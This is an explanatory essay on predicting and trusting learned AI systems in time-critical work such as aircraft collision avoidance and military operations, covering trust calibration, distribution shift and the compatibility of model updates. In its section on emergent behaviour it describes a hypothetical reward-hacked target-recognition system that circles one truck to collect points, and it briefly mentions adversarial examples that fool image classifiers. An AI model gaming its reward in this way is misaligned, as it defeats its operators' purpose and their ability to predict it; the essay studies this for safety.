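# Predicting and trusting learned AI systems in time-critical work

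## What is a time-critical partner, and what is calibrated trust?

In some work, such as flying, driving, operating weapons, dispatching emergency services and defending computer networks, people have only seconds or minutes to act on what a machine advises or does. Their equipment increasingly contains learned systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting to data or to reward. A learned system is harder to predict than a deterministic tool, which is programmed to a written specification and gives the same output for the same input and internal state. Most of the vocabulary for discussing how people depend on machines comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Researchers developed that vocabulary for autopilots and factory controllers, and it applies fairly well to learned systems.

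### A collision warning in the cockpit

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, ACAS II, that tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders (radio devices that report an aircraft's position and altitude). EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) describes the system's two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory helps the crew look for the other aircraft and get ready. A resolution advisory gives them a manoeuvre, such as a climb or a descent. In TCAS II, the long-standing version, the resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, according to a November 2024 circular from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The crew gets less time at lower altitudes. The traffic advisory comes only 10 to 15 seconds before the resolution advisory.

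A pilot can't easily check an advisory before following it. She would have to find the other aircraft by eye, perhaps at night or in cloud, and judge whether it was climbing or descending. The controller on the ground can't help much, because the system uses finer and more current altitude data than the controller's screen shows. If both aircraft carry ACAS II, the two units exchange messages and pick opposite directions, so if one crew is told to climb, the other is told to descend. ICAO (2022), the UN's aviation agency, therefore warns pilots against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, since doing so may shrink the gap between the aircraft.

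Two cases in the EUROCONTROL guide show what happens when one crew follows its collision-avoidance system and the other follows the controller. Near Yaizu in Japan, in January 2001, the crew of a Boeing 747 obeyed a controller's instruction to descend while their advisory called for a climb. The other aircraft, a DC-10, was descending on its own advisory. Violent last-moment manoeuvres prevented a collision but injured 100 people. Over Überlingen in Germany, in July 2002, a controller who didn't know about the advisories told a Tupolev crew to descend when their advisory called for a climb. They obeyed the controller and collided with a Boeing 757 that was descending on its own advisory. The collision killed 71 people. Under UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow the advisory at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would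 endanger the aircraft.

A task is time-critical, then, when a full check of the system's output would take longer than the time left to act:

$$t_{\text{check}} > t_{\text{left}}$$

The definition compares two durations, so no particular number of seconds makes a task time-critical. Lee and See's 2004 research review, *Trust in automation*, mentions the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and then ran aground. The crew relied on the faulty system even though they had a whole day to check the ship's position, so their task wasn't time-critical. The definition includes the word "full" because a pilot who can't verify an advisory can still notice that following it would endanger the aircraft. The exception in the British rule allows for this.

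TCAS II is a deterministic tool. ACAS Xa, a newer version that the European Commission (2025) also accepts, is harder to classify. It chooses advisories partly from a table of costs that engineers computed in advance. FlightGlobal reports that its logic uses a Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions whose results depend partly on chance. With either version, the pilot has to act on an advisory without time to reconstruct how it was chosen.

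### Tools and partners

A person operates a tool, whereas a partner senses, decides or acts alongside the person, and each has to adjust to what the other does. Even TCAS II is a narrow kind of partner, since it monitors nearby aircraft and selects a direction while the pilot flies. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a report that a US expert committee wrote with military operations in mind, counts a machine as a team member only if its work and the person's depend on each other and it has some freedom in carrying out its share. An infantry soldier may depend heavily on a helmet or a map, but neither is a member of the team.

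US defence research has a fairly well-documented history of trying to move machines across that line. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (31 January 2019) announced the Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, wanted learned systems that would continuously assess their own performance "in time-critical, dynamic situations" and report it to the people working with them. According to DARPA, existing systems could do well in conditions resembling their training but didn't tell users when those conditions had changed. DARPA's *CAML*, the programme's own page, says such a system should convey its strategy for the task, how complete its training was for that task, what might influence its actions, and how likely it was to succeed under given conditions. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies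 take on self-aware artificial intelligence* reports contracts worth about $21 million in total, awarded to SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems in autumn 2019. The programme has since ended.

Jiangying Zhou, the programme manager, illustrated the idea with a rider who must choose between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. The first distinguishes people from objects with 90 per cent accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times, while the second is 99 per cent accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times. Suppose the second car's record is 99 correct judgements in 100. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval then puts its true accuracy between about 94.5 and nearly 100 per cent, so it still beats the first car, though this depends heavily on whether those 100 trials took place in similar rain. The example isn't really time-critical, because the rider chooses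 before setting off. A warning during the journey, when the rain gets worse and a pedestrian steps out, would have to work much faster.

In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) judged that intelligent systems at the time were still largely tools and not true teammates. They also found that few US military research programmes on AI or autonomy studied human trust directly. Most tried to build trust into the systems through features such as reliability and explainability.

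Some critics object to describing the aim as building a "teammate". Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist whose 2021 argument the National Academies committee summarises, doubts that designers can deliver the perfect teammate the word implies, and expects users to be misled and disappointed. He prefers names such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves a person's goals and the person stays in control. The committee attributes similar points to Klein, Feltovich and Woods (2005) and Groom and Nass (2007).

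The committee grants that current AI falls well short of being a good teammate, but it defends the metaphor. It argues that describing what a teammate has to do gives designers a goal, and that coordination matters more as machines become more capable. "Team" doesn't imply equal authority, and the committee reports general agreement that the human should be in charge. It adds that a team need not be all human, since armed forces have long worked with birds and other animals.

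That last argument doesn't really address Shneiderman's worry. He is concerned with how the word affects users' expectations, and nobody expects a search dog to explain itself. Lee and See give his worry some support by citing studies in which people responded to computers much as they respond to human collaborators. If that is so, calling a machine a teammate could raise people's trust in it without improving the machine. The committee's case is stronger as advice to designers, who need to know when each party must hand over information or control. "Partner" is a useful word for that division of work, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the machine performs well.

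Time pressure is a problem for both camps, because both want the human in control. The committee cites a NATO working group (Boardman and Butcher, 2019) whose conditions for meaningful human control include time to engage with the system and alter its behaviour, and the ability to predict what it will do. In a time-critical task, time is scarce by definition, so the person has to rely on predicting the system's behaviour.

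### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as an attitude in which a person expects an agent to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting the system's output or leaving a task to it. Lee and See connect trust to reliance using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow.

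Trust and reliance do not always go together. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. A pilot may doubt an advisory but follow it because the law requires her to. Anyone who infers trust from behaviour will misread both cases. The second is more interesting for time-critical work because it shows that an organisation can decide in advance, by rule, whether pilots should rely on an advisory, so that a pilot does not have to spend the last 20 seconds judging whether she trusts it.

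Trustworthiness is a property of the system. It includes competence and reliability, regardless of what people think of them. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) found that people struggled to tell trust, trustworthiness and accuracy apart. In the study, 418 British adults each saw 15 outputs from a program that classifies skin lesions. For each output, they rated their trust in the prediction and its trustworthiness, and estimated its accuracy. The participants were lay people under no great time pressure, so a trained crew might do better. Still, answers to the question "How much do you trust this system?" may be rough guesses at its accuracy.

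Lee and See give three bases for trust: performance (what the system does and how reliably it does it), process (how it works), and purpose (why its designers built it). A pilot could trust the collision-avoidance system for its record, for its logic, or because she knows its designers meant it as a last resort against collision. Trust that rests on only one of these bases tends to be more fragile than trust that rests on several. With a learned system, the user often has little besides performance to go on.

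### Calibration, resolution and specificity

More trust isn't always better. Lee and See ask whether trust is appropriate, and they break that question into three properties.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. If one plots trust against capability, good calibration is the diagonal line. Above the diagonal lies overtrust, below it distrust. Lee and See open their review with an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and failed to take over even as it flew the aircraft into a crash: their trust sat far above the line. (Confidence calibration is a different matter. It is the match between the probabilities a system states and how often it is right, and it describes the system alone.)

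Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a driving system identifies obstacles correctly 95 per cent of the time in clear air and 55 per cent in fog, and a driver rates her trust in it at 80 out of 100 in clear air and 70 in fog. If half her driving is in fog, her average trust and the system's average capability are both 75, so she looks perfectly calibrated. But she trusts the system 15 points too little in clear air and 15 points too much in fog, because her trust falls by only 10 points when its capability falls by 40.

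Lee and See divide the specificity of trust into two kinds. Functional specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system, and temporal specificity is whether it does so at the right moment. A pilot whose trust has high functional specificity relies on a resolution advisory but doesn't steer by the traffic display, which the FAA describes as an aid for spotting other aircraft by eye. She also doesn't take silence to mean that no aircraft are nearby, because the system can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

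Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. The EUROCONTROL guide describes a failure of this over Brazil in September 2006. The crew of an Embraer business jet didn't know that their transponder had stopped working. The collision-avoidance system of an oncoming Boeing 737 could not detect their jet, and their own system had dropped into standby. Neither crew had any reason to trust the protection less. The aircraft collided, and all 154 people on the Boeing died. However good their judgement, the crews needed a signal that the protection was gone. ACAS Xa includes an alert for a transponder that unexpectedly goes into standby.

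The diagonal represents calibrated trust only if trust and capability share a scale. A rating of five out of seven on a questionnaire doesn't translate into a success rate, so a claim that someone's trust is "well calibrated" depends on how the researcher converted one to the other.

### Misuse and disuse

Poor calibration leads people to misuse or disuse automation, the standard terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Lee and See cite the A320 and the Royal Majesty as examples of misuse, and paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers as examples of disuse. For a single decision, the corresponding terms are overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance, which means rejecting a correct one.

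People who trust automation readily may not be the most likely to misuse it. In one experiment that Lee and See discuss, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest, as a hypothesis for further work, that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust.

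Disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, commonly starts with false alarms, and designers often cause those by ignoring how rare the danger is. Take an invented alarm that catches 99 per cent of real conflicts and goes off wrongly in 1 per cent of safe encounters. If one encounter in 1,000 is a real conflict, the chance that any given alarm is genuine is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.09$$

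Ten in eleven of the detector's alarms are false, even though it is accurate by most standards. An operator who learns to ignore them has sensibly calibrated her trust to her experience, but she will eventually ignore a real one. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* claims, based on simulations, that the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xa reduces needless alerts and cuts the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20 per cent.

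Disuse still occurs in aviation. According to *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, EUROCONTROL's network manager has ranked resolution advisories that pilots don't follow among Europe's top five operational safety hazards. Distrust may explain only part of this. An FAA circular quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation mentions crews who hesitate because of their air traffic control clearance or because they fear scrutiny from the regulator afterwards. Better calibrated trust wouldn't help pilots who believe the advisory but hesitate for these reasons.

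Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard for its effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the automation doesn't do. In time-critical work, this often means stepping in when the machine fails, and even an operator whose trust is perfectly calibrated may not have enough time to do so.

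## Why is a learned system harder to predict than a deterministic tool?

One might think a learned system is harder to predict than a deterministic tool because it can respond differently to the same input. This is mostly wrong. Once engineers stop training a neural network and freeze it, the network is a long but fixed calculation:

$$y = f_\theta(x)$$

A trained model computes an output $y$ from an input $x$ and its weights $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusted. The same $x$ gives the same $y$ every time, unless the designers add randomness, as they often do in chatbots and image generators. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of draft machine learning guidelines from the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, treats a deployed model simply as software.

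Predictability differs from determinism because it depends on who is predicting and what they know. Multiplying two 40-digit numbers is deterministic, but almost nobody can give the answer in advance. A casino can forecast its yearly takings from a roulette wheel fairly well even though each spin is random.

Determinism also helps with prediction less than it seems to. A camera on a moving car practically never captures the same picture twice, so the driver gains little from knowing that identical pictures get identical responses. She needs to know whether a slightly different picture will get a similar response. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) use "variability" for how much the output changes when the same input is repeated, and "stability" for how little it changes when the input changes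 slightly. Their example of an unstable system is a light that shows green above 50 per cent and red otherwise. The light is deterministic, but it will flicker if the reading hovers around 50.

### What people want to predict

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do. This includes correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones, so a system that solves a problem in a way nobody foresaw is still unpredictable. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study of military AI for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats predictability alongside understandability. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if they can follow why it does what it does. A system can have one quality without the other. For example, an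 operator may know from long experience that a target detector fails at dusk without knowing why.

The question "what will it do?" has several meanings. A commander might want to know whether a drone will perform as well in the field as it did in testing, which route it will take this afternoon, or what the consequences of sending it will be. A drone that finds its targets as often as it did in testing can still take an unexpected route because it is reacting to unmapped obstacles.

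For many purposes, it is enough to predict whether a system will succeed. Most people can safely predict that a strong chess program will beat them, though anyone who could predict its every move would play as well as it does. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that researchers should concentrate on predicting whether a system's performance or safety will be acceptable in a given case, since people often use AI to get outputs they couldn't have produced themselves. Time-critical work often requires predicting the system's specific actions as well. When two aircraft are about to collide, each pilot needs to know which way the other will go, and she can't work that out from knowing that the other machine generally performs well.

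There is also no clear line between predictable and unpredictable systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues reply that such a ban is hard to apply because predictability is a spectrum. They add that a highly unpredictable component might be acceptable if its effects were negligible.

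### Surprises from programmed automation

Programmed automation surprises people too. Much of the trouble comes from modes, which are settings that change what a control does. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner crash at Bangalore in which the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Selecting a new altitude at that point switched the automation to a mode called OPEN DESCENT, which cut the engines to idle and controlled speed by pitching the aircraft up or down. The pilot apparently did not know he had changed modes. The crew did not discover the change until 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

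Sarter and Woods also had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission designed to test their understanding of the automation. During an aborted takeoff, 13 of the 20 didn't realise that the autothrottle was controlling the engines, so they didn't disconnect it. Some could describe the settings correctly in the debriefing but hadn't been able to use that knowledge at the time. Only four handled the automation without error, and one of those said he was just following standard procedure. Later the pilots had to disengage an automatic approach quickly to avoid a collision. Most knew only one of the several ways to do it, and 14 wrongly thought that at least one inappropriate method was suitable, which could have delayed them.

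The pilots were experienced, and engineers had fully specified the logic of their equipment. Sarter and Woods blame the difficulties on faulty mental models (the pilots' working ideas of what the automation does) and on displays that made the automation's state hard to interpret. The difficulties arose mainly in abnormal, time-critical situations.

The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was ordinary programmed logic that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It acted on one sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crews lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew couldn't have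 learned to predict its behaviour by studying them. The Ethiopian Airlines crash happened even though Boeing had told airlines about the system after the first crash.

In all of these cases, though, engineers had written the logic down, so a pilot with the right document and enough time could have worked out what the machine would do. A learned system has no equivalent document. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, engineers design conventional aviation software so that other people can understand it, audit it, and trace its source code to functional requirements. If a requirement forbids advice to descend below a certain height, an auditor can find and check the lines of code that enforce it. In a neural network, training produces the low-level design, and nobody can trace that design directly to functional requirements. The network may well have learned to avoid advising low descents,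 but that behavior comes from a great many weights that jointly produce it on the examples tested, with no line of code for the auditor to check.

The difference between a flight management system and a neural network matters during pilot training. An instructor can teach pilots that selecting a lower altitude near the target changes the mode, because the flight management system follows a fixed rule. For a learned system, the instructor has mostly test results and has to guess what they imply about untested cases. In the last 20 seconds before a collision, the two systems are about equally opaque to pilots, who don't read source code in flight.

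### Errors with no visible boundary

Learned systems are imprecise, in the sense that their errors are statistical and people can't easily tell where they fall. The reason lies in how training works. In its commonest form, training looks for weights that make the average error over $n$ examples as small as possible:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

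$L$ measures how far the network's output for example $i$ is from the right answer $y_i$. The formula only averages these distances, so it doesn't control where the remaining errors occur. A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time might make mistakes equally often in all conditions, or it might be nearly perfect by day and very unreliable at dusk.

Programmed systems also make statistical errors, but people can often predict them because they know roughly what the system responds to. A smoke alarm responds to particles in the air, so people expect burnt toast to set it off. A neural network may respond to features that no person would think of using. UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* (2023) gives the example of a military ground vehicle whose navigation system often encounters trees near warehouses. Training may lead the system to associate the two, though they are unrelated.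 The system could then fail at a warehouse on bare concrete with no trees nearby, even though a person would find that warehouse the easiest to recognize.

Deliberate attacks give the clearest evidence that a network can treat inputs differently even when they look alike to people. UNIDIR describes an experiment in which researchers made a 3-D printed turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle. In another experiment it describes, a network classified a picture of a stop sign as a yield sign after a tiny alteration that left it looking identical to the original. Researchers constructed these cases on purpose, so they don't show how often such errors occur naturally, but they do show that how similar inputs look to a person is a poor basis for predicting what a network will do.

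As a practical remedy, Larwood and colleagues recommend breaking average accuracy down by type of case and checking separately whether the errors have a persistent structure. If they do, someone can at least describe that structure to the user. This only works for the types of case that testers thought to separate.

### Behaviour nobody specified

Some learned behaviour is emergent, meaning it arises from training or interaction without a designer asking for it. The best-known way this happens is through reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for their results, and gradually shifts towards whatever earns more. Engineers write the reward but don't specify how the system should earn it.

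In a hypothetical military case from UNIDIR, designers reward a target-recognition system for detecting trucks in an area. Suppose it gets one point per detection and the area contains six trucks. A thorough survey earns six points, but circling over the first truck and detecting it ten times earns ten. A system that learned to circle would be doing what the reward encouraged, but its behavior would baffle a commander waiting for news of the other five trucks. Developers find and fix many failures like this in training, but UNIDIR thinks it impractical to assume that they can always prevent them.

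An operator who knows what a system is for will naturally predict its behaviour from that purpose. This usually works well with a colleague, but it fails with reward hacking, where the system has learned to earn reward in ways that don't serve the purpose. The operator has normally never seen the reward, so they can't predict the behaviour from that either.

Unpredictability also comes from the interaction between a learned system and the person using it. Larwood and colleagues analyse an imaginary airport where a program recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. They based it on an incident in December 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a controller under heavy workload missed a chance to land it sooner. In their analysis, the controller and the program each run their own cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds.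 One failure they consider is a recommended sequence that keeps changing.

Suppose the program puts a delayed flight first and the controller begins moving other aircraft out of its way. Their new positions change the program's inputs, so it computes a different sequence and the controller starts again. Each recommendation may be reasonable for the traffic at that moment, but the delayed flight gets no closer to the runway. Engineers can damp this oscillation with hysteresis, which means requiring a larger change in the input before the output switches.

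Programmed systems can also interact badly, so emergence isn't unique to learned ones. But engineers can read the rules of two programmed systems and work out how they will combine, whereas they have to run learned systems together to see how they interact.

### The same input, a different output

If a system keeps learning during use, its weights change, so its output for an input $x$ at one moment, $f_{\theta_1}(x)$, need not equal its output for the same input later, $f_{\theta_2}(x)$. An update from the developer changes the weights all at once and can surprise users who are used to the old version.

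Outputs can also change while the weights stay fixed, if the system keeps a record of what it has already seen. Larwood and colleagues mention Bayesian inference, a method of revising probabilities as evidence arrives, in which presenting the same input repeatedly may give it more weight. Take an invented air-defence system that starts with a 10 per cent probability that an approaching aircraft is hostile. It receives a radar reading that is three times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one, and treats each repetition as fresh evidence. Each reading therefore multiplies the odds by three:

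$$\tfrac{1}{9} \to \tfrac{3}{9} \to \tfrac{9}{9} \to \tfrac{27}{9}$$

In probabilities, that is 10, 25, 50 and 75 per cent. If the system raises an alarm at 60 per cent, the third reading sets it off and the first two don't, although all three are identical. The calculation is entirely deterministic. An operator who doesn't know the system's internal state will nevertheless see it respond differently to the same thing. (If the three readings come from the same fault in the radar, they aren't separate evidence, and the alarm is a mistake.)

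Designers accept this because adaptation is useful. Blanchard and colleagues note that learning from past or present battlefield conditions may improve a weapon's performance but may also make it less predictable overall. Civil aviation has so far been more cautious. The first issue of the standard that SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting covers only non-adaptive models, trained before use on examples with known answers, and leaves reinforcement learning to a later issue. Freezing a system's weights makes it easier to test but prevents it from adjusting when conditions change.

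### Distribution shift

A frozen system can become much less reliable without any change to the system itself. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Part of its effect is simple arithmetic. If $a(c)$ is the system's accuracy in condition $c$, and $P_{\text{use}}(c)$ is how often it meets that condition, then

$$\text{accuracy in use} = \sum_c P_{\text{use}}(c)\, a(c)$$

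The driving system described earlier is 95 per cent accurate in clear air and 55 per cent accurate in fog. If 90 per cent of its test driving was in clear air, its test score was 91 per cent. On a route that is foggy half the time, its accuracy will drop to 75 per cent. Anyone who knows the two accuracies and the local weather can predict this drop.

A learned system is harder to predict in conditions that nobody tested. If the test drives for a car's vision network included no snow, there is no figure for how well it performs in snow. The network will still produce an output for any image of the right format, however little that image resembles its training data. A programmed tool can also meet unexpected conditions, but its specification usually states the range of inputs it handles, and engineers can program it to reject anything outside that range. Such a range is very difficult to define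 for camera images.

Shift can also change the right answer for the same input. Suppose an army starts moving ammunition in ordinary civilian lorries. The pictures look like those in the training data, but a classifier that labels the lorries as harmless is now wrong.

In one of UNIDIR's hypothetical scenarios, a surveillance drone patrols near a contested border. Its navigation system has learned from simulated trips and from footage the drone recorded. Over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and settlements, the vision system fails, and the drone drifts into the neighbouring country's airspace at a time of high tension. The neighbour may take this for a provocation and respond at once. Distribution shift is particularly dangerous in time-critical work because, as in this scenario, the first sign of failure may be the incident itself.

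UNIDIR (2021), announcing Holland Michel's later report on data problems in military systems, calls such failures "known unknowns", meaning that people can be sure failures will happen but can't anticipate the particular ones. Holland Michel describes the failure modes of autonomous systems as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", though "unforeseeable" seems too strong. Nobody can list every failure in advance, but a tester can often say that a vision system trained in summer will be worse in snow, which is reason enough not to use it in a blizzard. Engineers set such limits by stating an operating domain, the conditions within which the system is meant to work. Larwood and colleagues suggest a warning when a system nears the edge of its domain, or a safety margin around the domain, but concede that the edge may be difficult to detect and that validating such domains is an open research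 problem.

Newer systems have eased the problem somewhat. According to UNIDIR, large language models generalise better than earlier systems, but this brings other safety problems and more to test. One such problem is that when a system can handle most things, its users get fewer clues about what it can't handle.

### Can anyone foresee the failures?

Two systems with the same average performance may differ greatly in how predictable their failures are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an expected performance of 62.5 per cent across roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. System A's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, while System F's follows no simple pattern and possibly none at all.

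Simplify this to eight equally common kinds of road. A succeeds on the five straightest and fails on the three most winding, and F also fails on three of the eight, but nobody can tell which. A passenger with a map can predict A perfectly. For F, the best she can do is to put the chance of success at 62.5 per cent every time. One standard measure of a forecast, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for success, 0 for failure). Her score is zero for A, while for F it is

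$$0.625 \times (1-0.625)^2 + 0.375 \times (0-0.625)^2 \approx 0.234$$

A is also far more useful than F. A competent driver can let A drive on the five kinds of straight road and drive on the others herself, but she has no sensible way to divide the work with F. She might reasonably prefer A to a third system that succeeds 75 per cent of the time but whose failures follow no pattern. This supports the paper's claim that developers should prioritize predictability over raw performance, at least where a person can take over.

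The paper proposes building a second model that predicts when the first will succeed. This predictor can run before the main system does, which is attractive when time is short, since the passengers could learn before setting off that the road ahead is bad. But the predictor is also fitted to past cases, so distribution shift can make it less reliable too.

In practice, a person usually predicts what a learned system will do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of people watching a language model get something right or wrong and then judging where else it would succeed. The examples covered 79 tasks from two standard sets of test questions. People generalised consistently enough for the researchers to predict their judgements by computer, but the models' actual successes and failures didn't follow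 the same patterns. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

That last result has a fairly simple explanation. A weak model makes obvious mistakes, so people give it only easy questions, which it mostly gets right. When a stronger model answers a difficult chemistry question correctly, the user infers that it can be trusted with a simple dose calculation. That inference would be sound about a chemist, but the model may be bad at such calculations, in which case its correct answer has led the user to rely on it for a task it does badly.

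Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported a related problem in *Nature* in 2024. Larger and more heavily tuned language models did better overall but still made errors on easy versions of tasks whose hard versions they could sometimes do, so users could not safely skip checking even the easy tasks. Both studies tested models that are now old, and newer ones will fail on different questions. The way people generalise has probably changed much less, so the mismatch may well persist even as failures become rarer.

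If people guess wrong about a model, they could be taught where it fails. Earlier attempts had disappointing results, and in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated whether this was because there were no patterns to teach. They grouped the items in two datasets by their existing descriptive labels and found sizeable groups on which a language model was error-prone. Teaching users about these groups helped them anticipate when the model was likely to err, but the researchers found no such improvement in the accuracy of the user and model working together.

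One possible reason is that knowing where a system is weak doesn't tell a person what to do about it. Suppose a user knows that a model is wrong on 40 per cent of the items in some group. If she would get half the items in that group wrong herself, taking over from the model would lead to more errors. Knowing about the weakness only helps if she has a better alternative, or time to look for one.

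## What happens to people's expectations when the system changes?

A user learns where one version of a system fails, but developers keep changing learned systems. A one-off update replaces the model on a particular day. Periodic retraining replaces it on a schedule, perhaps monthly, using newer data. A system that learns during use has no separate versions, and two copies that started out identical can end up behaving differently. The draft aviation standard leaves out such systems for now.

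A user's knowledge of a system can go stale whenever the system changes. An update can make it wrong overnight, but someone can warn her that day. Small monthly changes are easier to miss, and they add up. Suppose each monthly retraining breaks 1 per cent of the originally correct cases that still work, and no later version repairs them. After a year the system fails on about 11 per cent of the cases the original got right, since $0.99^{12} \approx 0.89$. Its overall accuracy may still have risen if it gained more on other cases. When a system learns during use, there is no specific date on which to warn the user.

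### A better model and a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The system is 95 per cent accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors, so she may accept wrong predictions for elderly patients, which she had good reason to stop checking with the old version.

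They measure this problem with an idea from software engineering, where a new version is backward compatible if older software still works with it. Their compatibility score is the share of the cases the old model $h_1$ got right that the new model $h_2$ also gets right:

$$C(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\text{cases both models get right}}{\text{cases } h_1 \text{ gets right}}$$

A score of 1 means the update breaks nothing. A local version of the score measures whether the new model stays right only in the cases where the old one was right and a particular user trusted it. The local version is closer to what matters, since a new error does little harm in a case the user always decides herself. But a developer with thousands of users can't easily track when each of them trusts the model.

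Take an invented example with 1,000 cases. The old model is right on 900. The user knows the 100 trouble cases and overrides the model on all of them, getting 80 per cent right herself. The new model is right on 940 cases but fails on 40 that the old one handled:

| Cases | Number | Old model | New model | User's habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never a problem | 860 | right | right | accept |
| Newly broken | 40 | right | wrong | accept |
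| Repaired | 80 | wrong | right | override |
| Still failing | 20 | wrong | wrong | override |

With the old model, the team scores $900 + 0.8 \times 100 = 980$. With the new model and unchanged habits, it scores $860 + 0.8 \times 100 = 940$. The team gets 40 fewer cases right even though the new model alone gets 40 more right than the old one. The score would also be 940 if the user accepted all of the new model's answers, so her overrides no longer improve it.

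Compatibility here is 860/900, or about 96 per cent. This is not reassuring, because a new model that was right on 94 per cent of cases, with errors unrelated to the old model's, would score about 94 per cent by chance.

The example assumes that the user recognises the trouble cases perfectly, accepts everything else unchecked, and overrides with the same accuracy as before. It also assumes that the mix of cases stays the same and that all errors are equally serious. The assumption that her habits don't change is the least likely to last. Suppose she eventually learns to override on the new model's 60 failures, again with 80 per cent accuracy. The team then scores $940 + 0.8 \times 60 = 988$, 8 more than before the update.

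So the team loses 40 cases per 1,000 while the user has her old habits and gains 8 per 1,000 once she has new ones. She must handle five cases with the new habits to make up for each one she handled with the old. If the next incompatible update arrives before she has done so, the team may never benefit. A fully compatible model with the same accuracy would keep the team at 980 from the first day and reach the same 988 once the user learned which cases no longer needed overriding.

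Bansal and colleagues tested the effect in an online game. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to decide whether box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The researchers generated the right answers at random, so workers couldn't get better at the task itself and could only learn when to trust Marvin. It might, for instance, be wrong about blue squares. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could instead press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned them nothing.

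After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent. In one group, its errors stayed in the same region. In the compatible group, the region shrank, for example from blue squares to small blue squares. In the incompatible group, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. Workers in this group did worse than those whose Marvin never improved, while the compatible update raised scores.

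The payments partly explain the result. A worker who used Marvin perfectly would earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, so a single wrongly accepted object cancels the update's gain on 80 objects. The researchers chose a heavy penalty to imitate high-stakes work, which seems fair. But the game was easier than real work because players saw the result of every decision at once, while the doctor predicting readmissions might have to wait a month.

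The researchers also checked whether ordinary retraining produces compatible models. They trained classifiers on 200 examples and then again on 5,000, using data on reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. Performance rose every time, but compatibility ranged from 40 to 76 per cent. In the worst case, a simple statistical model of hospital deaths, the retrained version got wrong 60 per cent of the cases its predecessor had got right. Few updates in practice involve 25 times as much data, so typical updates may cause fewer new errors.

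### Trust when reliability rises or falls

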